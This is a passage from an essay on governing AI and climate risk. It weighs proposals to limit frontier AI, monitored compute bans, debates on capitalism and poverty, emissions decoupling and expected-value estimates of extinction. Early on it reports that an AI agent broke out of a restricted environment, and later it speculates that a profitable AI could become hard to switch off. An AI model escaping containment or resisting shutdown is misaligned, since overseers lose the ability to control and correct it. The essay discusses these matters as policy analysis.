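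Both proposals assume that a few leading companies can restrain themselves and check on one another. There is some evidence that they can, at least briefly. By its own account, OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September because an AI agent had broken out of a restricted environment, and Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks in November. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI does not specify in its post where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without answers to these questions, a company that expects its rivals to cheat has little reason to comply.

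In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Amodei has since called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A law could bind American companies that never volunteered, but it would not by itself bind foreign ones.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) rejects such restraint. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* argues that any slowing of AI will cause deaths by delaying technologies that could save lives. In an essay earlier the same year, he called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk. On that view, limits slow only the countries that obey them, and the others take the lead. This is a serious objection to a limit that one country adopts alone, but the difficulty of enforcing a limit does not show that the technology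 is safe. Andreessen's case also requires the danger to be small, because winning the race is worth nothing if advanced AI is likely to kill everyone whoever builds it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) believe that the risk from superintelligence is very large. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that nobody knows how to make it safe and call for a worldwide ban. Governments would move powerful AI chips into monitored facilities, and they suggest making it illegal to hold more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without supervision. Countries in the agreement would have to be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules, even in a country that had not signed.

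Yudkowsky and Soares assume the major powers will agree and can then detect violations, because few factories make the chips and large data centres are hard to hide. In this respect, AI would resemble CFCs more than biological weapons. Better training methods could undermine the comparison. If they cut the computing power needed for a given system by two-thirds each year, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years and eight in less than nine years. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore also ban research into more efficient methods, but a few people can do much of that research with little equipment. Outsiders already misjudge how much computing power companies use. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of its 2026 models with far less computing power than outsiders had estimated.

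A ban that failed after nine years would still have delayed the banned systems by that long. Whether the delay made people safer would depend on how much researchers could learn in the meantime about making the systems safe without building them.

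## Would a catastrophe reverse the verdict on the economic system

Subsidies for solar power and limits on AI change what companies do but leave the economic system in place. Some critics think these measures are not enough. They argue that capitalism itself produces the dangers and that a catastrophe would outweigh whatever it had achieved. Capitalism here means an economy based mainly on private ownership, markets and investment for profit, with varying amounts of state action. It is harder to judge than technology because judging it requires deciding which gains and dangers to attribute to it, then comparing it with other ways of running an industrial economy.

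### Which dangers belong to capitalism

Governments built the first weapons that could destroy civilisation, and rivalry between states explains these weapons much better than profit does. The US Army ran the project that produced the atomic bomb, and the chemical company DuPont built the project's main plutonium plant for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. The Soviet Union, which had almost no private industry, tested its own bomb in 1949 and later ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme.

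Capitalist and communist economies both burned fossil fuels. In the late communist period, the Soviet bloc used about as much energy per head as Western Europe, with incomes only one-third to one-half as high. *East versus West* (Nielsen, Warde and Kander, 2018) traced energy use per unit of output in coal-rich European countries back to 1800 and found that the gap between East and West opened only in the 1950s. Most of the gap came from inefficient electricity generation and a shift towards heavy industry. The study found no general wastefulness or lack of inventions.

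China is a more extreme case. In the Great Leap Forward of 1958–1962, Mao Zedong's government ordered people to make steel in thousands of small furnaces, where some melted down cooking pots. Emissions grew by 71% while output did not grow, according to Our World in Data's *Carbon intensity in China's recent history*. Between 15 and 33 million people died in the famine that followed. After the market reforms of 1979, emissions per unit of output fell by more than half. But the economy grew by about 10% a year, so total emissions rose by a billion tonnes between 1979 and 1990.

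Warming depends on total emissions, and an economy that halves its emissions per unit of output while producing four times as much emits twice as much as before. The comparison with planned economies therefore supports the claim that markets waste less energy, but not that they emit less. Markets also don't account for all of the environmental improvement after communism. *Transition to Markets and the Environment*, a study of manufacturing in 12 formerly planned economies, links improvement to stricter environmental regulation as well as to freer prices, open trade and privatisation.

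Solar power came from both private and public efforts. Bell Labs, the research arm of a private telephone monopoly, made the first practical silicon cell in 1954, space programmes bought the early cells, and governments later subsidised the mass market. AI also has mixed origins. It began with publicly funded university research on neural networks that industry mostly ignored. Private investors now pay for nearly all of the most advanced systems, however, and companies race to release them, so advanced AI is the large danger that can most plausibly be called a product of capitalism.

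Nobody can say what percentage of these gains and dangers is due to capitalism, for the same reason that nobody can divide the gains between vaccines and the clinics that deliver them. But we can at least apply the same rule to both gains and dangers. Anyone who credits capitalism with medicines because companies make them should also blame it for leaded petrol. Similarly, if governments get credit for public health, they should also be blamed for nuclear weapons.

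### The dispute over capitalism and poverty

The largest gain that people attribute to capitalism is the escape from poverty. In the familiar account, popularised by the psychologist Steven Pinker, about 90% of humanity lived in extreme poverty until industrial capitalism lifted them out of it. Sullivan and Hickel (2023), in *Capitalism and extreme poverty*, argue that this history is almost the reverse of the truth.

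Sullivan and Hickel object that the estimates for early periods rely on national income, which leaves out much of what people grew, gathered or shared. If a landowner fences off a forest and sells the timber, measured income rises even though the villagers have lost their firewood. They instead use height, mortality and the wages of unskilled city labourers. They divide a labourer's pay for 250 days' work by the cost of basic food, clothing and fuel for a family of four, so a ratio of 1 means the family can just get by.

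Sullivan and Hickel find that labourers in all five of the regions they study usually earned enough to live on, except during wars, famines and seizures of land. They date capitalism from around 1500 and find that wages, height and survival worsened as each region joined the capitalist world economy. Lasting improvement began in north-western Europe only in the 1880s, and elsewhere in the mid-twentieth century. Sullivan and Hickel associate this improvement with organised labour, anti-colonial movements and public services, though they say the causes need more research. Doctors were also learning which germs caused which diseases in the 1880s, so the timing alone can't show how much of the improvement came from politics and how much from science.

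Rutar (2024), in *Re-examining extreme poverty before and after the transition to capitalism, 1300s–1900s*, agrees that the 90% figure is unlikely but disputes when capitalism began and therefore what effects it had. Sullivan and Hickel follow a school of history that treats the whole network of European trade and conquest as capitalist. Rutar counts a country as capitalist when most producers depend on competitive markets and property is secure, and he takes sustained growth in output per person as the sign that this has happened. England met that test by the seventeenth century, France and Germany in the early nineteenth, and Spain, which conquered much of the Americas, only after 1850.

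On these dates, wages fell towards subsistence in cities that were not yet capitalist but held up in London. Two other cases support Rutar. Just before the Spanish conquest, about 51% of people in the Aztec Empire lived below the subsistence line and another 43% lived on it. Unskilled labourers in Japan lived in extreme poverty from 1741 to 1865, mostly before Western powers forced the country open. They grew better off as Japan industrialised. India's history fits Sullivan and Hickel's argument better. Labourers in the north and west lived comfortably above subsistence in the seventeenth century and lost ground as European power expanded.

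Each definition partly determines its result. If conquest and slavery count as capitalism wherever Europeans traded, capitalism is bound to have a terrible early record. A definition that requires sustained growth makes it unsurprising that living standards improved under capitalism. Rutar concedes that definitions can't be true or false, and accepts that Sullivan and Hickel's conclusions hold under their definition.

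China matters most for the recent record on poverty. Chen and Ravallion report that the share of Chinese people below the World Bank's line of $1.90 a day fell from almost 90% in 1981 to under 4%. Sullivan and Hickel prefer a line based on the local price of necessities. By that measure, China's poverty rate was 0.2% in 1990, rose to 68% in 1995 as the socialist system of cheap food broke down, and was still 24% in 2005. They take these figures from the economic historian Michail Moatsos, who doubted that people in 1990 could buy goods at the official prices. Moatsos finds that how one treats the Chinese data from before 1995 determines whether the world halved extreme poverty between 1990 and 2015.

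The doubt seems justified, because a real rise from 0.2% to 68% in five years would be among the worst economic collapses on record, yet China's child death rate kept falling. But the World Bank's line probably exaggerates the improvement, because it underweights food that the old system had supplied cheaply.

In Noahpinion's *Against Hickelism*, the economics writer Noah Smith replies to Hickel's earlier claims and shows that poverty has also fallen outside China. Smith does not credit free markets alone. India's growth sped up around 1980, a decade before its main market reforms, and Asia's successful countries combined private business with an active state. Hickel also attributes East Asia's success to state-led industrial policy. The two disagree about what to call such economies, but the evidence they share gives little support to either central planning or leaving everything to the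 market.

### A good bet can be lost

A surgeon who recommends an operation with a 99% chance of success has not made a mistake just because the patient dies. This defence of the surgeon assumes that the patient knew the risk, stood to gain from the operation and had no safer treatment available. To defend capitalism in the same way after a catastrophe, its supporters would have to show that people knew the risk, that those who bore it shared the benefits, and that nobody took more risk than the benefits required.

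Early users of coal did not know that burning it could cause harmful warming. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide would warm the planet, but he expected a warmer climate to be pleasant. Ignorance excuses the people of that time, but it doesn't make their choice a good bet, because nobody weighed the risk.

Scientific advisers had warned the American president about climate change by 1965, and the UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990. *Global CO2 emissions from fossil fuels are set to fall in 2026* (Ritchie and Rosado, 2026) reports that these emissions rose from about 9 billion tonnes in 1960 to a projected 38.2 billion in 2026. More than half of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels has been released since 1990. For those emissions the defence mostly fails, because people knew the danger, cheaper precautions were available and the worst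 losses fall on the countries that gained least. The defence is stronger where a poor country burned coal to supply its own people with electricity.

AI developers know about the danger too, since they describe it themselves. Lovely's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* quotes a remark Altman made months before co-founding OpenAI, that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Rollo's *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat* reports that Amodei puts the risk of extinction at 10–25%. In Jones's model with gamma at 2, that is well above the 4.9% worth accepting for faster growth alone, but below the 29% worth accepting if AI also halves death rates. So even at Amodei's estimate, accepting the risk might be reasonable for people now alive, provided that the medicine works and reaches everyone.

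People can state a risk without getting permission to impose it. Rollo objects that a few people are gambling with everyone's future without consent, and Häggström made the same objection to Bostrom's calculation. Developers often answer that somebody less careful would build the technology if they stopped. This may excuse a particular company, but it puts the blame on competition among companies, which is the critics' complaint about the system.

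### The account after severe warming

Even if warming halved incomes, 2% annual growth would make the average person in 2100 about 2.2 times as rich as today, though the poorest could be worse off. Bressler estimates that warming of more than 4°C would kill 83 million people by 2100. If each lost 30 years, the total would be about 2.5 billion years of life. The gains in life expectancy since 1950 would still be some 60 times larger.

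An economic system should be compared with other systems rather than with the present. Suppose that another system would have grown by only 1.5% a year but lost only 6% of its income to warming. Its people would be 2.8 times as rich as today, and better off than people in an economy that grew faster but lost half its income. If the other system grew by 1% a year, its people would be 2.0 times as rich as today and slightly worse off than those in the faster-growing economy. People would be richest, at 3.8 times today's income, in a market economy that gave up a tenth of a percentage point of annual growth to avoid most of the warming. Severe warming would therefore be grounds for condemning the failure to control emissions. Whether it was also grounds for condemning capitalism would depend on whether a capitalist country could have controlled them.

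### The account after extinction

Extinction would make a much larger difference. The next table gives an illustrative estimate of the years of life gained since 1950, when world life expectancy was about 46. The births and life expectancies are rounded UN figures.

| Years of birth | Births (billions) | Life expectancy above 1950 level | Life-years gained (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1969 | 2.2 | 4 years | 9 |
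| 1970–1989 | 2.6 | 14 years | 36 |
| 1990–2009 | 2.7 | 20 years | 54 |
| 2010–2025 | 2.2 | 25 years | 55 |
| Total | 9.7 | | 154 |

If all 8.3 billion people now alive died today, with an average of 40 years left, they would lose 332 billion years of life. That is more than twice the gain since 1950, and would leave a deficit of 178 billion years for the whole period. The estimate attributes every improvement since 1950 to the prevailing economic system, ignores income and assumes that the same people would have been born without it. It also leaves out people born before 1950, many of whom lived longer too.

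Extinction would take away far more life-years than these gains added, but the risk could still have been worth taking when judged beforehand. If people in 1950 could have known that the gains would come with a 10% chance of extinction in 2026, the expected loss would have been 33 billion life-years, against a gain of 154 billion. The gain would have exceeded the expected loss at any extinction risk below 46%.

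Counting future people makes extinction look much worse but hardly changes that threshold. The UN's projections imply about nine billion births between now and 2100, with a life expectancy of roughly 78. Suppose that without progress those people would live 46 years each.

| People counted | Balance without a catastrophe | Balance after extinction now | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born by 2025 | +154 billion life-years | −178 billion | 46% |
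| Also those born by 2100 | +442 billion | −592 billion | 43% |

With Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, the threshold would still be about 41%, because each of those people would gain 32 years from progress and lose 78 from extinction. This is true only if the alternative to progress is staying at 1950 death rates forever.

Capitalism would be much harder to justify if the alternative were a safer but slower system. If that system had brought the same improvements ten years later without any risk of extinction, and had caught up by now, capitalism's advantage would be only about 33 billion life-years. That would justify a 10% risk of extinction counting people born by 2025, 3% counting births to 2100, and about one in 24 million using Bostrom's figure. After an extinction, the verdict on capitalism would depend far more on whether such a system was possible than on how much good capitalism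 had done.

### Whether the fault can be corrected

Most economists describe pollution as an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the buyer or seller. Nicholas Stern, who led a review for the British government in 2006, called climate change the greatest market failure the world had seen. The remedy is to make the polluter pay. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $185 of harm and a factory could avoid emitting it for $80, the factory will still emit it as long as emitting is free. It will stop once a tax or permit costs more than $80. The Swedish writer Johan Norberg argues in *The Capitalist Manifesto* (2023) that rich market economies are best at inventing and paying for clean technology.

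The theory behind carbon pricing is sound, but governments have applied it weakly. Carbon taxes and permits raised a little over $100 billion in 2024, according to the World Bank. That is less than $2 per tonne of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Defenders of the market can blame governments for this. Structural critics reply that companies that profit from emissions use some of the profit to influence governments, so weak carbon pricing is itself a result of the economic system.

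In their view, capitalism has a built-in tendency to expand, because a company that doesn't invest and grow loses customers to one that does. If workers become 2% more productive each year and output stays the same, employers need 2% fewer hours of work, so governments pursue growth to prevent unemployment. Hickel proposes degrowth with guaranteed public services, and *Capitalism, Global Poverty, and the Case for Democratic Socialism* (Hickel and Sullivan, 2023) presents socialism as the alternative. The Japanese philosopher Kohei Saito goes further, drawing on Karl Marx's late notebooks to argue for "degrowth communism", in which communities own the main means of production and deliberately slow the economy.

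Steady-state economists, who follow Herman Daly, want to hold population and the use of materials at a level the biosphere can sustain. Many would still allow markets and private firms within those limits. Rollo, one of these economists, calls AI risk "the apex of growth mania" but dates the pursuit of growth for its own sake to the mid-twentieth century. If that is right, capitalism existed long before this pursuit began. Communist governments also pursued growth, sometimes more recklessly, so private ownership is not the only cause.

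Lovely applies the structural argument to AI. A system that could do any worker's job without wages would be extremely profitable, and it might be the most valuable thing in existence by the time it became dangerous. Lovely thinks it could then be harder to switch off than the New York Stock Exchange.

A simple calculation suggests why the usual remedies are weak here. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of adding $1 trillion to its value and a 10% chance of killing everyone. Its owners can expect to gain about $900 billion, less a tenth of what the company is already worth. Even if each life is worth only $1 million, a tenth of the figure used in America, the expected harm is $830 trillion. No company could pay such damages, and nobody would be left to sue. The owners would die too, but if they expect a rival to take the same risk, holding back may not save them.

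Liability can therefore correct many ordinary harms from AI but not extinction, which a government would have to prevent in advance by licensing, inspecting or forbidding the dangerous work. Such regulation is compatible with private ownership, as aviation and nuclear power show, but it needs a government that can resist very rich companies.

### Emissions and growth

Climate change allows a partial test of the two views, because many countries have tried to cut emissions while growing their economies. *10 Years Post-Paris* (2025), by the British research group ECIU, covers 113 countries and finds that 43 of them cut their carbon dioxide emissions while their economies grew between 2015 and 2023, compared with 32 in the decade before the Paris Agreement. Those 43 countries produce 46% of the world's economic output and 36% of its emissions.

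Many rich countries have cut emissions while growing their economies, even after counting the goods they import, so they did not do it only by moving factories abroad. The main reason is that low-carbon energy replaced fossil fuels, according to Our World in Data's *Many countries have decoupled economic growth from CO₂ emissions* (2021). *World economies' progress in decoupling from CO2 emissions* (Freire-González, Padilla Rosa and Raymond, 2024) used data up to 2018 and found that 49 countries had separated emissions from growth and 115 had not.

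The structural critics' best reply is that green growth is too slow. In *Is green growth happening?*, Vogel and Hickel (2023) examined 11 rich countries that cut emissions while their economies grew between 2013 and 2019. The University of Leeds reports in *Green growth not happening in high-income countries* that, at those rates, the countries would take more than 200 years on average to get close to zero emissions, and would emit over 27 times their fair share of the emissions allowed under the 1.5°C target. The 27-fold figure depends on how one divides the world's allowance among countries, but 200 years is too slow under any reasonable division.

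The latest world figures also support both sides. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that emissions from fossil fuels will fall by about 0.4% in 2026, but that total carbon dioxide emissions will still reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes because of fires and forest loss. Part of the fall in fossil emissions comes from the war in Iran, which closed the Strait of Hormuz and made oil scarce. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) notes that the projection's range includes a small rise in fossil emissions.

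Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. Corinne Le Quéré, who led the analysis behind that estimate, thinks faster deployment could start to bring emissions down within a few years. Dozens of countries have already cut emissions while their economies grew, although the world as a whole has not. Their record contradicts the degrowth economist Timothée Parrique's claim, in *A response to Corinne Le Quéré*, that green growth is a "zombie theory" that evidence has repeatedly refuted.

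Degrowth would make it easier to cut total emissions by 5% a year, but doing so would still be difficult. The table shows how fast emissions per unit of output would have to fall to achieve this.

| Yearly change in world output | Required yearly fall in emissions per unit of output |
|---|---|
| +3% | 7.8% |
| +1% | 5.9% |
| 0% | 5.0% |
| −2% | 3.1% |

Over the past decade, carbon dioxide emissions have grown by 0.3% a year while output has grown by about 3%, so emissions per unit of output have fallen by roughly 2.6% a year. Even if the world economy stopped growing, that rate would have to double to cut emissions by about 5% a year. If the rate stayed the same, output would have to shrink by about 2.5% a year, and it would be almost 30% smaller by the time emissions had halved. Hickel would exempt poor countries from shrinking their economies. If only the richer countries that produce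 half of world output shrank theirs, their output would have to fall by nearly 60%, or by less if governments cut the most polluting activities first.

Most emissions cuts therefore have to come from clean technology under any economic system. Slower growth in rich countries could still help, particularly if it reduced wasteful energy use, but a long recession might reduce investment in replacing coal plants.

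### Whether a rival would have done better

People often compare the real version of the economic system they dislike with an imagined version of the one they prefer. Capitalism with a high worldwide carbon price has never existed, and neither has a large industrial democracy that chose to shrink its economy. Central planning has existed, and judging by the Soviet Union's energy use and weapons programmes, it was no safer than capitalism.

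Mixed economies have a better record, though they differ widely. China accounts for about half of the emissions the world avoids through renewable energy and electric vehicles, according to the Global Carbon Project. The Chinese state directs much of the investment, while private manufacturers compete fiercely to cut costs. China also produces 32% of the world's fossil emissions, so the same arrangement has supported the use of coal too.

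Degrowth is largely untested. A democratic government that made its voters poorer might lose power before it could reduce the risk, but one that offered shorter working hours and better public services might last long enough. A degrowth government would also have to deal with existing nuclear arsenals and with countries that kept growing. But the lack of examples is weak evidence that degrowth is impossible, since few governments have had a reason to try it.

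AI development could plausibly have been safer under a less competitive system. Without investors to satisfy and rivals to beat, developers could have tested each system longer before release, and fewer people might have funded general-purpose systems at all. Public ownership alone would not have been enough. The American and Soviet governments raced to build nuclear weapons without any commercial reason, and two governments that owned their AI industries could race in the same way. Removing that pressure would require an agreement that each country could verify, whoever owned the companies.
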